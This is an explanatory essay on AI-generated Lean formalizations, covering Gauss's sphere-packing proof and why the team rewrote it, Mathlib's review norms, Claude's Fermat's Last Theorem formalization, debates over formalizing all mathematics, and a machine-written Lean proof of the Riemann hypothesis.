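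## The sphere-packing formalization: machine-written code in a human project

In early 2026, a small team formalizing a theorem about sphere packing received a complete proof all at once from a company that had used its own AI system to write it. The proof was tens of thousands of lines of Lean code. Lean accepted it, but the team eventually decided to discard the code and write its own.

### The theorem and the project

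The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions, the densest arrangement is the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges. In eight-dimensional space, a point is a list of eight numbers, and a ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of a center. Maryna Viazovska (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, proved that no arrangement in eight dimensions is denser than the E₈ packing. The centers of its balls are the lists with an even sum whose entries are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Neighboring centers are √2 apart, and the balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

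Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 how a suitable function sets an upper limit on the density. The function must never be positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a combination of waves, must never be negative. Viazovska found a "magic" function that gives a limit of exactly π⁴/384. She built it from modular forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists study. She won a Fields Medal in 2022.

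Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, met Viazovska in November 2023 after a talk by Kevin Buzzard. According to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, he hoped to learn the mathematics from her by formalizing it. She wrote the first version of the blueprint in 2024. The number theorist Chris Birkbeck and two students, Seewoo Lee and Gareth Ma, joined that summer. Lee had an algebraic proof of the last step that looked easier to formalize than Viazovska's, so the team used his. In June 2025 they opened the project to volunteers, who could reserve tasks from a public list and join a weekly online "packathon".

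Nobody doubted the theorem, so the point of the project was what Tao calls the implicit goals, in this case understanding the theorem better and producing code that other people could build on. By January 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of code and all the main definitions. The largest missing piece was a proof that the two parts of the magic function equal their own Fourier transforms, apart from a minus sign in one case. The argument moves a path of integration through the complex plane, and one path touches a line where the function isn't defined.

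The team was happy to use AI, and revised AI-written contributions to meet its standards before accepting them. In autumn 2025 the company Math, Inc. showed them that its system, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the code, including an integral they had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of this work and then stopped contacting the team.

### Five days

On January 29, 2026, Jesse Han, the company's chief executive, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee the next morning. Han said he needed help with the 24-dimensional version of the theorem, which Viazovska and four colleagues had proved soon after the 8-dimensional one. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had already done so.

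The team spent the next weeks reviewing the code in private. They checked that Gauss hadn't changed any definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that it didn't seem to exploit tricks in Lean's programming features. David Renshaw, an engineer at a national institute for computer-aided mathematics, ran the proof through a separate checking program. Meanwhile, Gauss finished dimension 24. On February 23 the team and the company announced the proof for dimension 8, and they announced the one for dimension 24 soon afterwards.

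Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Gauss took five days and brought the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, which a later pass cut to 60,000. Dimension 24 took two weeks, with the published paper as the only guide. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the two proofs together reached 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened them to about 200,000. Math, Inc. credited the team's blueprint and code, cited the team's estimate that dimension 8 alone would have taken six more months, and promised to help keep the code usable.

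In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said the company had too few staff to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so they concentrated on Gauss. They then tried Gauss on Viazovska's proof as a test, and the complete formalization surprised them. He conceded that in their excitement they hadn't fully considered the consequences, and that it might have looked like deliberate secrecy from outside.

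"It was our project," Hariharan told the magazine. The team had set aside part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis. Avigad (2026), Hariharan's doctoral advisor, writes more bluntly in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the company chose to work in secret to get a splashy result. He uses a colleague's phrase for this, "drive-by proving". The two sides disagree more about motive than about what happened. For over two months the company did not contact the project, which had a public list of who was doing what. A single message would have given the team time to replan the thesis.

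Avigad feared that the company's announcement would present almost two years of work, mostly by early-career researchers, as a success for AI alone. He also feared that it would declare the project finished, leaving little reason for anyone to improve the code. Patrick Massot, the author of the blueprint software, expected the same throughout formalization. In a comment that Bessis quotes, he advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that AI companies were less likely to destroy. The sphere-packing team kept going, which counts against the most pessimistic version of that prediction. But it had a Fields medalist among its leaders and a doctoral student who had started the project himself, and most formalizations have neither.

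### Why the code was hard to use

Formalizers judge a definition partly by its API, the basic facts that come with it. The term is borrowed from programming, where it means the part of a program that other programs use. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) give the example of the real numbers. Mathlib builds them from infinite sequences of fractions, but outside a few files it relies only on general facts about them, so the maintainers could replace the construction without disturbing the rest of the library.

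In the days after the announcement, Hariharan, Browning and colleagues (2026) went through the new code in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread in the project's chat forum. Birkbeck had an AI tool list the definitions that Gauss had added. It found 161, and as far as he could see almost none had an API. Most were simple, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane. Buzzard pointed out that such names can make things worse, because the only way to prove anything about them is to unfold them, which means replacing each name with its definition. A proof that does this depends on exactly how the definition is written.

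Birkbeck did find one definition with an API. It concerned the width of a cusp, which is roughly the length of the step after which a modular form repeats itself. Mathlib already had a definition of this. Slightly simplified, these are the name, input and output of each version:

```
-- Gauss
cuspWidth (Γ : Subgroup SL(2, ℤ)) : ℝ

-- Mathlib
Subgroup.widthInfty (𝒢 : Subgroup (GL (Fin 2) ℝ)) : ℝ
```

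Both versions take a group of two-by-two matrices, which describes the symmetries of the form, and return a real number. Gauss's version accepts only matrices of whole numbers with determinant 1. Mathlib's accepts any invertible matrices of real numbers, so it also covers a group that contains the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (0, 1). Gauss then proved that its version of the width is positive, mostly by citing Mathlib's more general lemma.

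The narrow version is enough to check the sphere-packing theorem, but the next person to work on modular forms would have two definitions of the same thing and have to prove that they agree. In *Formalizing modular forms*, Loeffler (2026) describes a related nuisance from his own work, which the project used. On paper, a matrix of whole numbers is also a matrix of real numbers, but Lean treats the two as different types, so the code fills up with conversions between them. He found that stating results more generally avoids many of these conversions.

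Gauss also repeated itself. Hariharan and colleagues write that a person would often turn a recurring step into a lemma, while Gauss would write it out again. It proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, such as the Fourier transforms of particular bell curves. Some single proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Someone who wants to improve a repeated step has to find every copy, and long proofs compile slowly.

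The new code was also laid out differently. Thomas Browning noticed that whole folders had replaced two files from the human project. In April the team was still working out how closely Gauss's proof followed the blueprint. The company said which version Gauss had started from but wouldn't share the record of later changes, so reviewers couldn't follow how the code had developed.

Maintenance is also a problem, because Mathlib's contributors keep renaming lemmas and revising definitions, which can break automated steps. A maintainer can usually see what a short broken proof was meant to do, but in a proof of several hundred lines, they first have to work out what the broken step was for. *Lean Refactor* (2026), which presents an AI system for tidying proofs, gives some evidence that tidying helps. In its tests, the tidied proofs compiled under more of the later releases of Lean and Mathlib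 than the originals did.

The code also had strengths. Gauss had handled the awkward path of integration and proved a general result about modular forms that the blueprint listed as a nice extra and Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. The clean-up pass removed this result, presumably because the main theorem didn't need it, and Poiroux put it back when Birkbeck asked. Loeffler judged the quality of the shortened code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

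### Starting again

At first the team planned to bring Gauss's code up to standard and merge it, and invited volunteers to help. By April, Hariharan and colleagues were reporting that Gauss's proof had been easier to generate than to cut from 80,000 lines to 60,000. In October, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reported that the team had found cleaning up the code more trouble than it was worth. They had found it better to throw the code away and write a good version, still with a lot of help from AI.

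It makes sense that rewriting was easier, because tidying the code means working out what each piece does, removing duplicates, choosing better definitions and repairing every proof that used the old ones. Someone who starts again chooses the definitions before writing any proofs. Writing the proofs used to take the most work, but AI can now redo many of them, so there is less reason to save the old ones.

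Avigad and his co-authors conclude that, apart from demonstrating the technology, the company's effort "contributed nothing to mathematics". This seems a little harsh. Gauss worked from the team's definitions and blueprint, and its success showed that they were sound enough to prove the theorem. A team about to spend months on a better version can use that information. But that is little to gain from 60,000 lines, and the company could have provided it without surprising anyone.

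### Verification and canonization

Hariharan and colleagues distinguish formalizing a proof from writing high-quality code that others can reuse, and they call the latter the next frontier. Alex Kontorovich, who leads the PrimeNumberTheoremAnd project with Tao, calls the step between them canonization. It turns a one-off formalization into library mathematics that is, in the words Bessis quotes, "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". Kontorovich adds that canonization can change the definitions and sometimes even the statement of the theorem. Replacing Gauss's definition of the width of a cusp with Mathlib's is a small example.

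Verification suits AI because Lean clearly accepts or rejects each attempt. No program can determine whether a definition is the right one, and mathematicians sometimes find out only when they try to use it for something else. Developers who want to automate canonization therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as proof length, compile time, or another model's evaluation.

*Lean Refactor* describes a model that looks up tidying strategies in a database, and reports that it cut the cost of compiling by more than 30%. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) goes further toward canonization, with a system that works in four steps:

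1. It picks out pieces of a long proof that might be useful elsewhere.
2. It designs general lemmas to cover them.
3. It proves those lemmas.
4. It rewrites the original proof to cite them.

The system produced better-stated lemmas and more readable proofs than a simpler method did. But its test proofs solved problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and *Lean Refactor* also used competition problems. These proofs are mostly self-contained, so they are a weak test of whether a system can fit new definitions into a growing library.

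According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin suggested leaving much AI code untidied. They proposed a separate library for AI proofs, called "merely true", with very permissive rules that ignore duplication and generality. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) argues against waiting for a complete library, because good autoformalization is useful in itself and gives people a stronger reason to build one. In sphere packing, though, people had already built most of what Gauss needed.

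### Will better models tidy the code themselves?

Gauss's proof dates from early 2026, and that spring Bessis rated the best models' ability to canonize code as barely above zero. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, but two studies from the autumn found that AI-written code still differs a lot from Mathlib. Buzzard has also carried on with his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem since Anthropic announced its version in September.

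In November Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-written libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. They count a library as human-written when people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it.

| Measure | Three human-written libraries | Four AI-written libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller facts proved inside a proof, per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Median length of a proof, in code symbols and words | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
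| Share of definitions and theorems that other files can't use | 1 to 4% | 14 to 37% |
| Share of the code in items used exactly once | 31 to 43% | 37 to 61% |

A fact proved inside a longer proof is not available to any other proof, so the table shows much the same habits that the sphere-packing team complained about. Some of the difference comes from the purpose of the code. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89 of these internal facts per theorem, about as many as the tidier AI libraries. But the archive closes off only 3.3% of its definitions and theorems to other files, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in how much code is closed off. Mathlib has also had years of revision, while the AI libraries are new.

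Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much shorter a proof could become if its author proved each repeated piece once and then reused it, and how much of that saving the author had achieved. OpenAI's formal proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Excluding proofs that call automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation, and once this is accounted for, they have no more repetition to remove.

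Both studies measured what AI systems write when people mainly want a correct proof. Neither asked a model to tidy a library to Mathlib's standard, so they can't show that the models would fail at this. The sphere-packing rewrite suggests that AI can do much of the work when people choose the definitions and review the results. The human-written libraries in the table also suggest this, since some of their code may have started as an AI draft. AI may soon be able to choose good definitions as well, but a developer who wants only a verified theorem has no reason to ask for them.

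It's also possible that tidy code will matter less. Birkbeck joked in the chat that an AI might not mind unfolding definitions all the time, and that future AI systems might decide "API is for the weak". This could be right for code that only machines will use, though slow compilation and broken proofs would still be problems. Code like that wouldn't help the sphere-packing team much, because Hariharan had started formalizing the proof to learn how it works.

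## Mathlib and Fermat's Last Theorem: building a shared formal library

Gauss's sphere-packing code was hard to reuse partly because it didn't fit Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Mathlib's maintainers insist on general definitions and reusable lemmas so that strangers can build on each other's work. In August 2026 an AI system wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem five times as long as Mathlib, and by October mathematicians were arguing about how to formalize everything else.

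### One definition for each object

Mathlib's volunteers maintain one large library instead of many small ones because any part of mathematics could be useful in any other, as Rothgang explains in *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026). This only works if everyone uses the same definition of each object. Lean can confirm that a definition is well formed, but not that it describes what its author meant. According to Mathlib's statement of its values, reviewers therefore pay the most attention to definitions.

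In a calculus textbook, the derivative of f at x is the number that (f(x + h) − f(x))/h approaches as h shrinks to 0. A library could copy this definition for functions of one real number, but it would not work for f(x, y) = xy, because the step is then a pair (h, k), and dividing by a pair is not defined.

Mathlib instead defines the derivative as the linear rule that best predicts how f changes after a small step. At the point (3, 5), the step (h, k) changes xy by 5h + 3k + hk. When h and k are small, hk is negligible, so the derivative is the rule that turns (h, k) into 5h + 3k. For x² at 3, the rule turns h into 6h, and a step of 1 gives the textbook's answer, 6. Slightly simplified, these are the name, input and output of the textbook's derivative and of Mathlib's version for one variable:

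```
-- Textbook
derivative (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) : ℝ

-- Mathlib
deriv (f : 𝕜 → F) (x : 𝕜) : F
```

Here 𝕜 can be the real numbers, the complex numbers or the p-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference. F can be a space of numbers or of vectors.

If Mathlib had started with the textbook definition of the derivative, contributors would have proved the product rule, the chain rule and many other facts about it. Anyone working with complex numbers would then have needed a second definition and new proofs of the same facts, and anyone working with p-adic numbers would have needed a third. Wherever two definitions overlapped, someone would have had to prove that they agree. Replacing the first definition later would have broken proofs that depended on its exact wording, including proofs in outside projects. Mathlib's contributors choose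 general definitions partly to avoid such changes. When they do have to replace a definition, they leave notes in the code to help other projects adapt.

They state theorems generally for a similar reason. Dropping an unnecessary assumption from a theorem means that nobody who cites it has to prove that assumption. Mathlib even defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so that some theorems about integrals hold for every function. This convention is convenient for authors, but a reader who sees that an integral equals 0 has to check whether the function is integrable.

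This generality can make the library harder to read. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, a concept every mathematics student learns. Authors instead write `Module K V`, using a more general notion that includes vector spaces. The maintainers want people who don't write code to be able to use the library, and they say much work remains.

### How a contribution gets in

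By August 2026 Mathlib had 770 contributors. Sixty people formally review contributions, and 28 of them are maintainers, the only ones who can give final approval. Mathlib's guide for contributors describes the usual path:

1. The contributor submits a small, self-contained change. Rothgang suggests aiming for 100 to 200 lines after a few smaller ones.
2. A server compiles the library with the change, which must not contain a `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.
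3. The change joins a public queue. Anyone can comment on it, and the contributor revises it.
4. A reviewer who thinks it is ready recommends it to the maintainers. About a third of accepted changes go through this step, and maintainers pick up the rest directly.
5. A maintainer approves it, and a program tests it once more and adds it to the library.

When the maintainers accept a change, they also agree to repair the code indefinitely, whenever a new version of Lean or a change elsewhere in the library breaks it. Their slogan is "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point". They therefore ask for readable proofs and for the basic lemmas that let other people use a definition without looking inside it.

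Mathlib had around 3,000 open submissions in September 2026, with more than 600 in active review, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That is about ten active submissions per reviewer, and not every reviewer knows every field.

Contributors may use AI, but they have to disclose it, explain how they used it and label submissions that contain a lot of AI-written code. They may not use AI to write comments on GitHub or in the community's chat forum, and the maintainers don't accept reviews by AI. In a forum debate about disclosure (Lean Zulip, 2025), one participant thought a label was irrelevant and that people who flood the queue with poor submissions should simply be banned. Rothgang replied that knowing how somebody used AI changes what he looks for in a review.

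Many reviewers also won't review a submission unless its author is human. Most of Mathlib's contributors learned to write good Lean from reviewers' comments, and teaching a newcomer is often worth more than the code they submit. Training newcomers is a good example of what Tao calls an implicit goal, since some of them become reviewers. If the maintainers put AI-authored submissions through the same queue, the library would grow faster for a while, but reviewing those submissions wouldn't train anyone.

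### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He has about £1 million over five years from the EPSRC, a British research funder. He promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and create an interactive document for exploring a modern version of the proof.

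On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI system Claude had formalized the whole theorem in 11 days, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original argument. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for a large prime p, the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would describe a very unusual curve, called a Frey curve. Wiles and Taylor showed that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, one of the highly symmetric functions that Viazovska also used. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a very simple kind, but no such form exists.

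The new argument covers prime exponents from 17 up. An earlier formalization by Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez covered every odd prime below 37. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so only the exponent 4 was left, and Fermat had proved that case himself.

Claude's first attempts failed because its agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng built with colleagues at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph of theorem statements, much like a blueprint, so agents can see what to prove next. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which helps agents find and reuse it. Peng's group at Columbia, DAPLab (2026), explains that people and AI agents can work on the same project in parallel.

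The plans still had errors, but the agents caught many of them. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they found several false ones early. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, one agent checks a lemma that another had estimated would take a few days. It finds that the lemma needs Ribet's theorem, which the plan estimated would take months. People mostly suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

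Buzzard compiled the code and confirmed the result with comparator, a separate program that checks a proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. The Next Web reports that he also had an AI agent list every line that wasn't a definition or a proof, in case the code exploited a bug in Lean, and inspected about 100 lines himself, finding nothing suspicious.

| | Buzzard's project | Anthropic's formalization |
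|---|---|---|
| Argument | A modern proof | Wiles and Taylor's original argument, simplified |
| Assumptions | Results known in the 1980s | Lean's standard axioms |
| Resources | About £1 million over five years | 11 days and about six billion tokens of model output |
| Supporting theory | General objects, submitted to Mathlib | Deep theorems proved only in the cases the argument needs |
| For readers | An interactive document about the modern proof | A written walk-through and web pages for browsing the code |

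The Next Web estimates that the tokens would have cost about $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. Comparing this figure with the grant slightly favors the AI, because people had already done some of the work. Claude started with Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and the earlier formalization. The grant also pays for work that Anthropic didn't attempt.

Number theorists learned little from either project about whether the theorem is true. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he was already 99.9% sure of the proof, and that most of his colleagues were completely sure. He was excited because the same methods could check less familiar papers, including ones that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down properly. He suspects there are gaps in the literature on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number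 theory to other fields, and hopes machines will find them.

Opinions differ on how useful the 13 million lines are. Buzzard told Anthropic that such code was now robust enough to build on, because the proof has many layers and each one supports the next. Justin Asher argues in *Formalize everything, now!* (2026) that the next project can't simply reuse it, since the background theorems cover only special cases. Both can be right, because Claude wrote the lower layers for this particular proof. The code contains about 29,500 theorems and 533,000 supporting lemmas inside individual proof files, or about 18 private lemmas per theorem. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

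Even in an acceptable form, the code would overwhelm the review queue. Without its automatically generated parts, it is about 10.5 million lines long, which would make more than 50,000 submissions of 200 lines each.

### The case for doing it well

On October 16, 2026, seven people who work on Lean and Mathlib (Buzzard, Avigad, Commelin, Morrison, Degenne, Oliver Nash and Adam Topaz) published their views on formalizing all of mathematics. They support the goal but fear that a rush to formalize everything would waste millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses, discourage people from doing better work and set the field back by decades. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

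Their main point is that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal proof is only as valuable as what people can do with it. Part of the joy of formalizing by hand, they write, is realizing that a concept could be more elegant or better suited to its purpose. For this reason, they expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value. They see more value in the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, because the prose version was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean proof persuaded mathematicians the result was correct.

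They also praise two results from AI companies, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on the density of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Both contributed to understanding, and other mathematicians later used them.

They want mathematicians to work with an AI that writes formal proofs as it explores an idea, while Lean immediately rejects the wrong steps. Without a large, well-organized library, the AI would have to rebuild decades of background before it could try anything new. Alonso's *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (2026) summarizes their plan to expand Mathlib, write roadmaps for other areas and create a nonprofit platform on which mathematicians control the tools. They also want support for two newer efforts, a library written by AI systems called Tau Ceti and a project called Formal Frontier, in which AI agents turn texts into formal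 libraries (41 so far). They estimate that most of mathematics could be formal within three years, perhaps sooner.

All of these libraries should follow the same basic rules, including building on Mathlib, avoiding duplicate definitions, reviewing additions publicly and linking results to the existing literature. The seven also reject accepting poor code now and fixing it later.

The claim that a poor formalization is always worse than none seems too strong. A poor formalization of a doubtful paper could still expose a gap, as Buzzard hopes to see in the Langlands program. When nobody doubts the result, a poor formalization does harm mainly through what Tao calls the incentive gap. Buzzard has carried on, but his grant pays for more than the theorem, and a doctoral student choosing a first project might well pick something else.

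### Faster, or without AI

Asher published the case for speed a few weeks earlier. He supports the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, around 4,000 times the size of Mathlib.

Asher's best evidence is the unit distance disproof. Its new argument is short, but it uses class field theory, a large part of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines. The complete version took 1.2 million, so nearly all the work went into the background. Every project that starts from a different gap in the library has to do a similar amount of background work, and Asher would rather do it once.

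Despite its title, his essay asks for a single public library rather than a pile of unrelated code. The library would define each concept once and link every theorem to its informal source. He differs from Avigad and colleagues mostly in urgency and scale, and their main disagreement about quality is whether people have to review code before it enters the library.

thequantummilkman supports a shared repository in which a server would merge any submission that compiles. Human reviewers would only be taking time away from Mathlib, on this view, though the blogger worries that AI companies will prefer to keep their code to themselves and claim the credit. AINTLIB, a number theory library whose blueprints Chris Birkbeck of the sphere-packing team hosts, puts the tidy-later approach into practice. AINTLIB relaxes its standards on purpose and uses AI both to review new results and to clean up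 and generalize them continuously.

In February, Buzzard asked on the Lean forum what would be wrong with building such a library (Lean Zulip, 2026). He pointed out that AI could solve Erdős problems in Lean but couldn't work on problems in the Langlands program that nobody could yet state there. AI might write the missing definitions quickly, and he asked whether and how the resulting library would eventually collapse.

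Tau Ceti is a compromise in which people write and review the roadmaps, AI systems write and maintain all the code, and other AI systems look for faults in it. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative are supporting the project, which is an experiment according to its own description. This division of work seems the most promising, since human reviewers could never read 10 billion lines. But a roadmap doesn't settle every definition, and a mistake in a basic one spreads to everything that depends on it. People could reasonably check the definitions and main statements closely and leave most proofs to machines. The Annals Challenge concentrates on those definitions and statements, asking for formal statements of the theorems in a leading journal without their proofs.

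Other formalizers, including some of Avigad and colleagues' closest friends and colleagues, strongly oppose using AI for large-scale formalization. One argument for their position comes from Mathlib, where even well-meant AI submissions can burn out the reviewers everyone else depends on. Another is that people learn less when a machine formalizes a proof for them. Farmer's "free approach," described in *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library*, could reduce the need for machine-written proofs. It keeps the precision of formal logic but doesn't require authors to prove and check every detail with a proof assistant, so a library can concentrate on communication.

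A ban would work within one library, where people decide what to accept, but companies would keep formalizing elsewhere. Those who avoid AI would probably have to accept a smaller library with a different purpose. Rothgang already describes Mathlib this way. He recommends Tau Ceti to people who just want a large open library, and compares Mathlib to Bourbaki, the group of mostly French mathematicians who rewrote much of modern mathematics in a general form. Such rewriting is close to the textbook stage of what Tao calls digestion.

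### What is missing beyond Mathlib

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by thirty-two mathematicians, recommends that the community build "connected, curated mathematical repositories". Currently, a researcher may have to look for a theorem in a paper, its formal version in a separate repository and its latest numerical improvement somewhere else.

The links between formal and informal texts are the furthest along. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formalization of the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the code has about 16 million lines, and permanent tags connect every Lean declaration to the passage it came from. Readers can use a tag to find the passage, but they still have to compare the two versions. Asher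 made this comparison for the Fermat code and found that its statements often specialized or repackaged the literature instead of translating it.

Formal code could also change how people read proofs. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) argues that mathematicians need better ways to communicate ideas, because proofs have grown rapidly in size and complexity while most papers are still linear text. Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller have built a demonstration in which the reader chooses how much detail to see, and Buzzard is still working on an interactive document that would take this further. According to Alonso's *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»* (2026), Kunal Marwaha, one of Prove2Me's builders, proposes organizing the whole network of formal results into modules that more people can understand.

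Search works well within Mathlib. Loogle finds theorems by their formal content, and LeanSearch accepts ordinary phrases such as "convex cone". Outside Mathlib, Reservoir lists Lean packages, and Palomar indexes audited formalizations of important results. LeanPool gathers large projects in one repository but allows duplicate or conflicting definitions. Researchers can use these services to find theorems that have already been formalized, but before combining results from two projects, they may still have to prove that the projects' definitions of "modular form", for example, are equivalent.

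Databases that update related bounds when one improves are the least developed, although one exists for exponents. Tao, Timothy Trudgian and Andrew Yang published the Analytic Number Theory Exponent Database in 2025. It records known bounds on exponents, such as the ½ in x^½, that describe how fast various quantities grow, and the rules for deriving one bound from another. By searching for the best combinations of these rules, they found several new bounds, including some on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function could lie off the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them.

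Tao's spreadsheet for explicit number theory would also have to track the exact constants, which authors often leave out of their papers. In January 2026 he announced a project to build one, the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network. Lean can supply some of the entries. Rothgang lists a 2026 formalization, done partly by AI, of the prime number theorem with older and newer error bounds. But a Lean theorem with a fixed constant doesn't update when somebody improves a result it relies on. Its author has to state it with the constant as a variable, for example "if the first bound holds with constant C, the second holds with 2C". Mathlib's reviewers ask for the same kind of generality.

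The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much such a spreadsheet would have to recalculate. Until then, many explicit bounds on the primes relied on a computer check by Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian, which showed that all the zeros up to a height of 3 trillion lie on the line the hypothesis predicts. The proof removes that limit. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 up, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · log x / (8π). For x equal to a trillion, the error is at most 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion primes. Every published constant that relied on the older check can now be improved, but in most cases somebody still has to find the papers and redo the arithmetic one at a time.

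## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking 17 million lines of machine-written code

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as code, without a paper. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive that he had produced with Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) points out that its 17 million lines are likely more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody was going to read them all, but within a day mathematicians were confident that the proof was correct, because people only had to read the statement and independent programs could check the rest.

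### The statement

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which is about 1.645 when s is 2. The sum settles on a value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one way to extend it to a differentiable function on all the complex numbers except 1. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It is also 0 at infinitely many other points, the first at about ½ + 14.13i. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these other zeros have real part ½. Each one adds a wave to the count of primes, and a larger real part means a larger wave, so the hypothesis limits how far the count can stray from its expected value.

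Mathlib already had a formal version, which comes from the work that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

- `def` introduces a definition, and `Prop` is the type of statements. The code states the hypothesis without claiming that it is true.
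- `∀ s : ℂ` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` is the assumption that zeta is 0 at s. The arrow after each assumption means "implies".
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where zeta has no value. Lean's functions need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Since n = 0 gives −2 and n = 1 gives −4, this excludes the trivial zeros.
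- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half.

Small details can change the meaning of a Lean statement. Here `1 / 2` means one half because the real part of s is a real number. For natural numbers, Lean's division discards the remainder, so `1 / 2` would be 0.

The statement also depends on `riemannZeta` being the right function. Readers can confirm this without studying its definition. Mathlib has proofs that the function equals the sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function has both properties.

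Alpöge's final file contains the theorem `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. The lower-case name refers to the proof, and the capitalized name refers to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Four more theorems include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

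Other theorems are much harder to state. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-written library Tau Ceti. He hadn't met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that it isn't easier than the intended theorem.

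### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Claude had worked on the Riemann hypothesis earlier that year. According to Anthropic, it could not solve the problem, but the attempt led to a new result about the zeros, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined. Alpöge's timeline for the proof runs from October 6 to November 16.

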